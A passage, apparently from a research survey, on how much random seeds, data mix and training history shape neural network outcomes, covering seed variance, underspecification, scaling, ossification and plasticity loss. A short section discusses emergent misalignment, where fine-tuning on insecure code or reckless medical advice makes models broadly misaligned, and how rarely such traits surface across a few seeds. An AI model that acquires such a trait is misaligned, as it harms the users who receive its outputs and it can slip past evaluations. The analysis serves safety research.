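The image networks behaved similarly. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold and added a penalty on large weights, the 26-point gap shrank to 0.3 points. Adam, the algorithm used in the BERT experiments, reduced it to 4.3 points without the penalty. Language models usually train with a version of Adam and some weight decay, so the size of their starting weights is unlikely to have such a lasting effect. Changing the seed is also a much milder change than changing the size of the starting weights. With the smallest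 starting weights, validation accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points across ten seeds. The experiment is best read as evidence that repeated passes should not be counted as extra data.

### Data that settles the choice between rules

Differences between runs can also persist after adding data if all the new data fits more than one rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested this by varying the kinds of sentences in the training data while keeping the total number the same. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each dataset.

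Every training question was consistent with both of two rules. The correct rule for English moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "does", to the front. The shortcut moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for "The dog who can't swim can run". The correct rule gives "Can the dog who can't swim run?", while the shortcut gives "Can't the dog who swim can run?" On a test made only of such sentences, a model that always used the correct rule would score 100% and one that always used the shortcut would score 0%.

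Each dataset in the main experiment had 50,000 of these questions and 50,000 statements that the model had to copy. Qin and colleagues varied where an extra clause appeared in the statements. In some, it interrupted the main clause, as in the sentence about the dog. In others, it came at the end, as in "The dog can chase the cat who can't swim". Copying doesn't require either question rule, but Qin and colleagues argue that tracking grammatical structure makes interrupted sentences easier to predict, and that this carries over to the questions.

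When the statements were nearly all of one kind, different seeds mostly gave the same result. Models that copied only interrupted sentences strongly favoured the correct rule. In a separate comparison, none of the 50 models learned the correct rule when every copied statement had its extra clause at the end. With a mixture, such as 10% of statements with the clause at the end, some runs settled near 100% and others near 0%, while many never settled and kept swinging between the rules during training. Every run scored 100% on ordinary test questions, so neither those scores nor the training loss showed these differences.

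Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct grammatical structures among the interrupted statements, while keeping the number of statements fixed. With at least 50 structures, the models reliably learned the correct rule. With fewer than 5, training was stable, but the models applied the rule only to structures they had already seen. Runs were unstable with 5 to 20 structures.

Data can remove path dependence by leading every run to the same mistake. When 99% of the statements had the clause at the end and the rest were varied enough, the models reliably learned the shortcut across seeds.

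More data therefore reduces this kind of path dependence only if it determines which rule the model learns. Making a dataset ten times larger with more of the same mixture doesn't change the proportions of its two kinds of sentence. Qin and colleagues did not vary the total amount of data, so a much larger mixture might still lead runs with different seeds to learn the same rule. Their models were also tiny, with at most six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, and they caution that the results may not hold for larger ones.

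The same reasoning applies to the 100 BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned. Another 400,000 sentence pairs of the same kind would probably not have made the copies generalize alike, but a much smaller set of pairs with swapped subjects and objects might have. Ten times as many examples of insecure code would also still contain no answers to unrelated questions, so models trained with different seeds could still answer those questions differently.

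## Can variation between runs rise before it falls?

Variation between runs can rise with scale before it falls. This happens when each run either learns a skill or doesn't, because runs differ most when success and failure are about equally likely. Small models may behave alike only because nearly all of them fail. Experiments with dozens or hundreds of seeds show the pattern in small networks trained on artificial tasks, but there is much less evidence from language models.

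### The variance of an all-or-nothing outcome

Suppose a fraction p of runs learn a skill, and those runs score g points higher on a test than the runs that don't. If the failed runs score f, the average over all runs is f + pg. A successful run is (1 − p)g above the average and a failed run is pg below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)²g² + (1 − p)p²g² = p(1 − p)g²

This is zero when every run fails or every run succeeds, and largest when p is one half. If failed runs score 20 and successful ones score 80, the gap is 60 points and the results are:

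| Runs that succeed | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 18 | 18% |
| 30% | 38 | 27 | 42% |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 50% |
| 70% | 62 | 27 | 42% |
| 90% | 74 | 18 | 18% |

(Differences among the successful runs, and among the failed ones, would add to the variance.)

If larger models succeed more often, a researcher who tests only models in the top half of the table will conclude that training becomes less repeatable with size, while one who tests only the bottom half will conclude that it becomes more repeatable. Testing too few seeds can hide the variation. For example, when 10% of runs succeed, five runs will all fail 59% of the time.

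### Sudden jumps from gradual changes

To see whether real training behaves this way, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from scratch hundreds of times. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. In another, they learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 steps and were tested on 60 steps, with 250 seeds at each size.

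None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. When the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, a separate cluster of successful runs suddenly appeared. As the models grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Some runs failed at addition even at the largest sizes, but the cluster of failures disappeared in the counting task.

This variation may explain some emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. Researchers usually train only one model per size. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of learning a skill at one size and a 60% chance at the next. There is a 36% chance that only the larger model learns it, which would look like a sudden gain, and a 16% chance that only the smaller one does.

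Other researchers have argued that strict scoring creates these jumps. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 98% to 99.5%, its chance of getting all 40 digits right rises from 45% to 82%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by its highest loss on any token, which changes smoothly as a model improves, and the runs still formed two clusters.

The chance of success doesn't always rise with model size. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer models on the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded. Seed variance could therefore rise and fall more than once as models grow.

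### Language models with a new last layer

Zhao and colleagues used existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters because pretraining language models dozens of times would have cost too much. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The main experiments used 80 seeds.

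When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or better. As the share of relevant data grew, the runs went from mostly failing, to split, to all succeeding. Success required only the modest skill of answering with one of the four options, which the models scoring near zero hadn't learned.

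With the 10% mixture, the larger model's runs did not split in accuracy, and all of them scored about 25% or better. This suggests that seed variance falls with size, though longer training may explain part of the difference, because the larger model was trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for only two. The larger model's runs did split at lower proportions of MMLU data, and their loss on the questions still formed clusters that were not visible in accuracy.

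All the runs at each size inherited most of their weights from one pretrained model, so the experiment can't show how often separate pretraining runs would split. The split can be invisible in ordinary measurements, as it was in the training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster across 80 seeds.

*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) found similar results with a more ordinary kind of fine-tuning, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a larger one. Training collapsed with some seeds but not others. But the study used only three to six seeds per setting and about 700 training examples from one domain, so the same split might not occur with more data.

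### When larger networks agree on the worse solution

A larger model can also be more consistent in its own answers while differing more from models trained in other runs. Zhao and colleagues showed this with Qin and colleagues' task, in which models turn statements into questions by either the correct grammatical rule or a shortcut. With three layers, the scores from 80 runs formed a single cluster around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so most models applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

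The extra layers let each model follow a rule reliably, but the seed still influenced which rule it learned. If a fifth of the larger models had learned the shortcut, their scores would have had a standard deviation of 40 points. Even larger models might all learn the correct rule, but the experiment didn't test models with more than six layers.

Variation between runs rose and then fell in a sorting task. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers between 1 and 256. Successful runs all sorted lists of that length almost perfectly, but some used both attention layers and others used only the first. Only the runs that used both layers could also sort much longer lists.

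The two methods differ on longer lists because the numbers are closer together. The average gap between neighbouring numbers is about 15 in a list of 16 and about 2 in a list of 128. Networks that use one attention layer have trouble with small gaps, which are too rare in short lists to affect the training loss much.

Gatmiry and colleagues then varied the network's width, with 70 successful runs at each width. At a width of 32, every run used both layers. About half did at a width of around 61, and none did at 80. Variation between seeds therefore rose and then fell as width increased, but the widest networks all learned the method that fails on longer lists.

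Harder tasks had the opposite effect. When the range of possible numbers grew from 64 to 512, the share of runs that used both layers rose from almost none to most. If developers give larger models harder tasks, the two effects could partly cancel, and the split between runs could last over a wide range of model sizes.

The result was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one version of the task, 26% of runs used both layers. Increasing the scale of the second layer's starting weights from 0.010 to 0.013 raised this to 100%, while increasing the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. With two attention heads per layer, every model could sort longer lists, so the failure may be limited to very simple networks. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether seeds matter in this way for larger models trained on natural data.

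The same rise and fall can occur without an all-or-nothing outcome. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) varied the width of an image classifier from one-eighth to four times the standard width. Variance rose and then fell as width increased, and the same happened with other network designs and datasets. The theory that variance falls as 1/width may therefore describe only networks beyond the peak. However, they trained their networks on different subsets of the images, so their variance reflects differences in the data as well as the seed. They also found that deeper networks had higher variance, so it may matter whether a model grows in width or depth.

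### Many solutions that fit equally well

Runs can split like this only if the training data allows more than one solution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and recovers after D days on average. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.45 and D is 4. Both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and only 12% in the second. A program that fits the model to early data may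 return either pair, depending on its starting guess.

To find similar ambiguity in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained them repeatedly with different seeds and gave them stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't check. In one experiment, they pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models scored similarly on the ordinary test, from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations for various occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. McCoy and colleagues had already found the same problem with grammar in their copies of BERT.

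### Do larger models narrow the choice?

D'Amour and colleagues also compared 50 runs of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 30 runs of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. The stress tests used distorted photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual positions and settings. Accuracy and its standard deviation across runs are in percentage points:

| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation |
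|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Its accuracy varied more between runs than ResNet-50's on altered contrast and ObjectNet, less on pixelated images, and about as much on the rest. We would expect the contrast result if the smaller ResNet-50 networks had similar accuracy mainly because they nearly always failed. The results on pixelated images show that variation can also fall sharply while accuracy rises from a low level.

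The larger networks agreed more on individual images. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers on 16.0% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 6.4% and 25.3% for two BiT runs. On ObjectNet, disagreement was 69% of the error rate for ResNet-50 and 53% for BiT, so agreement improved more than the gain in accuracy alone would suggest. But the BiT runs all started from the same pretrained weights, which would make them agree more at any size, while the ResNet-50 runs started from scratch.

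D'Amour and colleagues suggest that, as models grow, underspecification may account for more of the remaining errors on unusual inputs. Yang and colleagues' results partly count against this, because when their image classifiers did worse on unusual images, most of the extra error was shared between runs.

A more recent experiment found less variation in the larger model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds, using models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Across three choices of training data, the standard deviation of the test score was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the smaller model and at most 0.5 for the larger one. This is one of the few direct comparisons of reinforcement learning runs at different model sizes, but three runs give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from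 about half the measured value to six times it.

The larger model's programs also varied somewhat in how they failed, which its average score does not reflect. With one choice of training data, the rate of failures from exceeding resource limits had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for the score.

Disagreement might also move to harder questions as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what share of the error in Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters came from inconsistency. As the models grew, this share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. They sampled many answers from each finished model, so their results don't measure differences between training runs.

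Some of that rise may just reflect better performance. If a model answers a question correctly a fraction p of the time, its error rate is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so variance makes up a share p of the error. A model that improves from 10% to 50% on a hard question therefore makes less consistent mistakes, because it gets the question right more often.

### Could a harmful trait follow this pattern?

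The emergent misalignment results were consistent across seeds in only two models, both very large, and mixed in three others. This pattern fits an all-or-nothing outcome that becomes more likely as models grow. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a model may need to reach a certain size before the effect appears reliably, but with only two seeds per model, a gradual rise in the chance of misalignment could produce the same results.

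But the outcome may vary by degree rather than being all-or-nothing. The alignment score is continuous, so a moderate effect could be significant on only one of two seeds even if the scores from many seeds would form a single cluster. One of the three models with mixed results was also among the largest. Researchers would need dozens of seeds at each model size to see whether the scores form two groups.

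If there is a peak in variation, its position probably depends on the training data as well as the model's size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned.

Rare traits are the hardest to detect. If 1% of runs acquire a harmful trait, there is a 90% chance that none of ten runs will have it. If a larger model raises the rate to 10%, the standard deviation between runs triples, but there is still a 35% chance that none of ten runs will have the trait.

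## Can the trend be extrapolated to frontier systems?

The trend in repeated pretraining runs can't be extrapolated to frontier systems with any confidence. The largest known training run used about 57,000 times as much computation as the largest set of repeated runs, and curves that fit the existing measurements give very different predictions at that scale. Repeating a run with new seeds also tests only one kind of path dependence. Deliberate changes early in training can have lasting effects even where seeds barely matter. Those effects shrink in larger networks when the data stays the same, but it is unclear whether they shrink when the data grows along with the network.

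### The gap in computation

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Making a prediction takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more. As of July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. The repeated pretraining runs were far smaller:

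| Repeated runs | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues, smallest | 14M | 300B | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 20 million |
| van der Wal and colleagues, largest | 410M | 300B | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 680,000 |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3B | 100B | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 640,000 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3B | 21B | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7B | 210B | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 57,000 |

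The models with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters extend the evidence less than their size suggests. Both sets trained on less text than the largest PolyPythias runs, so one took about as much computation as those runs and the other took half as much.

The finding that larger models agree more comes from the PolyPythias models alone. The largest of these took 29 times as much computation to train as the smallest, and Grok 4 took 680,000 times as much as the largest. On a logarithmic scale, the gap up to Grok 4 is four times as wide as the range these models cover.

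The gap has probably widened since Grok 4's release in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run finishing in October 2026 would use nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations, over 400,000 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter runs. Such figures are rough. For example, Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. That fourfold range is small compared with the gap.

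Developers could narrow the gap without repeating a frontier run. If they split one percent of Grok 4's training computation between ten seeds, each run would use 57 times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter runs, but still only a thousandth of what Grok 4 used.

For fine-tuning, the evidence is limited by too few seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models of up to 671 billion parameters, but only twice each. Frontier systems also differ from small pretraining runs in more than size. Developers change the training recipe as they scale up, partly to avoid loss spikes, and they add reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training data.

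### Three curves through the same data

The pretraining variances that Zhong and colleagues measured on MNLI, which fell from 0.017 in their smallest BERT model to 0.007 in their largest, are the obvious numbers to extrapolate. As an illustration, we can draw three curves through those two models and extend each to a trillion parameters. (The parameter counts here are approximate.)

The first curve is a power law, in which the variance V depends on the number of parameters N as

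V = a / N^b

with b equal to about 0.26. The second adds a floor of 0.005, so that

V = 0.005 + a / N^b

and b is then about 0.52. The third is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which falls by 0.0067 for every tenfold increase in parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Measured | Power law | Power law with floor | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 11M | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
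| Small | 29M | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Medium | 41M | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Base | 110M | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Large | 340M | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Extrapolation | 1 trillion | | 0.0009 | 0.005 | below zero |

The first two curves fit the five points about equally well. Over the measured range, they never differ by much more than 0.001, the precision of the published figures, and both miss the Small model's value by about 0.004. But at a trillion parameters, one prediction is more than five times the other.

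The straight line comes closest to the three middle points, but it is the only curve that must be wrong, because it predicts an impossible negative variance above about 4 billion parameters. A good fit to these five models is therefore a poor reason to trust a curve beyond them.

The power law's prediction also depends on how parameters are counted. About 8 million of Mini's 11 million parameters are in the table that converts tokens into numbers. Leaving that table out of the count for both model sizes raises the prediction from 0.0009 to about 0.0014.

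A larger experiment could distinguish the first two curves at well under a trillion parameters. At 7 billion, the power law predicts a variance of about 0.003 and the curve with a floor predicts 0.005. Ten pretraining seeds might be enough to tell these apart, since the variance is averaged over thousands of questions. But neither curve allows for variation that rises before it falls.

Whichever curve is right, the pretraining seed would make little difference to the answers. A variance of 0.0009 adds about 0.2 percentage points to the share of questions that exactly one of two models gets right, and a variance of 0.005 adds 1 point. But fine-tuning variance rose from 0.036 to 0.043, and a power law through those two values reaches about 0.065 at a trillion parameters. Total variance would then be higher than in any of the five BERT models, and exactly one of two separately trained models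 would be right on about 13% of questions, compared with 10% for Large.

That prediction is no more reliable than the others. But it means that extrapolating the same experiment's results in the same way gives a fall in path dependence if we count only pretraining and a rise if we count both stages.

A trend in an average also may not hold for a particular behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found that Large was less likely than Mini to be right on at least 4% of MNLI questions, although its overall accuracy was about 10 points higher. Improvement on a question from Mini to Medium was also a poor predictor of improvement from Medium to Large. Among questions that Medium got right about equally often, the correlation between the two gains was only 0.03 to 0.33. So if an unwanted behaviour becomes rarer between two small models, that is weak evidence about how common it will be in a larger one.

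### When every seed agrees

Even if the variance between seeds falls almost to zero, training could still be sensitive to deliberate changes, like the brief penalty on large weights that one commenter described under Hebbar and Hubinger's post. The commenter found the effect notable because it appeared in a very wide network trained on very simple data, where they would most expect training to be independent of its path.

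Path dependence may be low for the loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. The seed experiments fit that description fairly well.

Another commenter counted induction heads, the parts of a model that copy earlier patterns in the text, as evidence against path dependence, because they form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. The commenter had also noticed, anecdotally, that the timing is very sensitive to how a model represents the positions of words. If so, induction heads are a small example of the problem, because their timing is stable across sizes but can still change with one design choice.

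Measuring this second kind of sensitivity requires a different experiment. The survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) argues that the field has no standard way to measure how much a model's training history matters. It proposes training models in pairs that share a seed, making a specific change to one run in each pair, and comparing the two models' outputs. The change could be clearing the training algorithm's averages of past gradients, for example, or swapping two stretches of data.

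Pairing can save a lot of computation. If scores have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, and the changed and unchanged runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference within a pair is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

If σ is 1 point and the two scores are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If ρ is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.6 points, and a fifth as many pairs give the same precision. This reduction in pairs may be small for changes made at the very start of training, though. Kwok and colleagues found that altering a single weight early in training was enough to make two networks diverge. After that, the shared seed may no longer keep their scores close.

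In the bracket experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, a short early phase of language model training changed scores more than a new seed did, and the effect was not clearly smaller in larger models.

### Ossification

A deliberate change can also be a whole stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared language models trained only on Python code with models of the same size trained first on ordinary text and then on Python. If training always ended in the same place, a long enough stretch of Python would erase the difference between them.

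Earlier training on text usually helped. With 300,000 characters of Python, a pretrained model with 40 million parameters did as well as a model trained from scratch would have done with about a thousand times as much code. But when code was plentiful, the smallest models did better without pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python each size of model needed to come within 1% of the best loss it could reach. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, small pretrained models did not catch up with models trained only on code.

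Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and compared pretraining to bad starting weights that a model has trouble recovering from. One commenter under Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited the finding as proof that current training is highly path dependent. It is good evidence that a model's history can have a lasting effect on its loss, but the effect was clearest in models with only about a million parameters. Hernandez and colleagues also used settings chosen for training new models on ordinary text. They did not check whether better settings would remove the effect, and they thought large models might behave differently.

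The benefit of pretraining, by contrast, grew with size. When code was scarce, Hernandez and colleagues could describe the amount of extra Python that pretraining was worth, D_T, by

D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. A model with ten times the parameters therefore gets about 2.4 times as much from the same pretraining. So larger models may be less likely to suffer from their history, but it doesn't follow that their history matters less.

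### How long do larger models stay adaptable?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured when earlier training starts to interfere with new learning. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and recorded how quickly its loss fell.

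In the larger models, practice with other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually it made Vietnamese harder to learn at every size, though the changes were small. The 5-million-parameter model got worse straight after the first cycle, while an 83-million-parameter model got worse only after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

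T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table for tokens. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of less than two. Extending the formula gives:

| Parameters | Tokens before the decline | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion | 540 |

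Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues made the first two predictions themselves. The third extrapolates much further and has all the problems of the BERT curves. The formula also fits some of the original model sizes poorly. Taken at face value, it still suggests that ossification mainly affects small models trained for a very long time. The usual estimate of the compute-optimal amount of training data is about 20 tokens per parameter, far below any figure in the table. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, past the predicted onset of roughly 10 trillion.

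Three of the smaller models also became slower to learn Vietnamese after long training on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so the slowdown does not require abrupt switches between languages. A steady mixture is also closer to ordinary pretraining.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a model that other researchers had already trained. They fine-tuned several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but 2 to 3% worse afterward. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the formula, but the learning rate also changed between the two OLMo-1B checkpoints, which may have contributed to the decline.

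To remove that problem, Springer and colleagues trained their own small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the finished weights did more damage to the models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

This complicates the claim that more data reduces path dependence. Longer training on more text seems to make the predictions of separate runs more similar, but it also made the weights of these models more fragile. Small changes in how a developer fine-tunes such a model could therefore have larger effects.

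### Changing the first half of training

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested directly whether the influence of early data shrinks with size. They trained two versions of each model that differed only in their early data, gave both the same later training, and measured the difference in final performance on the main task.

In one set of experiments, small image classifiers first trained for 30,000 steps on either correctly labelled images or images with random labels. All then trained for another 120,000 steps, three quarters of them on correct labels. Narrow networks that had started with random labels remained noticeably less accurate. The difference shrank sharply in wider networks and almost disappeared in the widest.

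By the end of training, the networks had mostly forgotten the random labels, so a test for the early behaviour would not have revealed its lasting effect on the narrow networks. Harwani and Zheng suggest that wide networks recover because they have spare units. In wider networks, the units most active after training on the random labels generally overlapped less with those active at the end, although this pattern was weaker for the most active 1% of units.

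In the language models, by contrast, the effect persisted. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more data. For the first half of training, some models were trained on English and the others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was the same for both groups, with three quarters of the steps on English. At all three sizes, the models that had not started on English finished with a higher loss on English.

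This result is weaker than it looks, because the two groups trained on different amounts of English. English made up 87.5% of all training for the models that started with it and 37.5% for the rest, so some of the difference may come from the amount of English rather than the order. Harwani and Zheng report that each half of training was largely long enough for the models to converge. But the billion-parameter model trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, and models with so little data would normally keep improving with more. A cleaner test would give both groups the same text in a different order.

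They also tried replacing 30% of the ordinary training steps with some of the later English, spread throughout training. This reduced the harm in the billion-parameter models, but it also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%, so the same doubt remains about whether timing or quantity made the difference.

The image experiments are better evidence, and they show that wider networks are less affected by their early data when the task stays the same size. Frontier developers increase data along with parameters, so the result for their models depends on whether spare capacity grows or shrinks. The language experiments were meant to test this, but they can't yet show which happens.

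### Comparing models from different developers

Frontier developers rarely have a reason to train the same model twice, but they train many similar ones. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its projection implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If models from different developers make the same mistakes, the details of training might seem to matter little.

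Suppose two models each get 20% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions, and they would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%. If they chose the same wrong option on 8%, their mistakes must have a common cause. That cause could be a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, in which case the agreement would be better evidence about the test than about the models.

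Shared training data is another possible cause, since developers all draw heavily on the public web. This is less of a problem for the question of path dependence than it seems, because two runs of a single recipe share all their data, and we'd expect them to agree for the same reason. Agreement caused by shared data would still show that the data mattered more than the details of each developer's procedure.

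Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is a more serious problem because it can copy the accidents of the first model's training as well as its skills. If a teacher model picked up a habit by chance, ten students trained on its outputs might all share it. Their agreement could be mistaken for strong evidence that training always produces the habit, but they would amount to only one independent sample, since a different random seed for the teacher could have changed all ten. Training on web text written by earlier chatbots could have a similar but weaker effect, even if no developer intended it.

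There is also direct evidence that different developers' models remain distinct in some ways. The classifier that Suzuki and colleagues trained could usually identify which developer's model had written a text. This doesn't rule out convergence in knowledge or reasoning, because models with recognisable writing habits can still make the same mistakes.

A developer could avoid both distillation and differences in recipe by repeating post-training from a single pretrained model. This would cost much less than repeating pretraining, and even with ten seeds it would have an 89% chance of revealing a trait that appears in a fifth of runs. But it would measure only the variation that post-training adds, because any habit that came from the pretraining seed would appear in all ten models.
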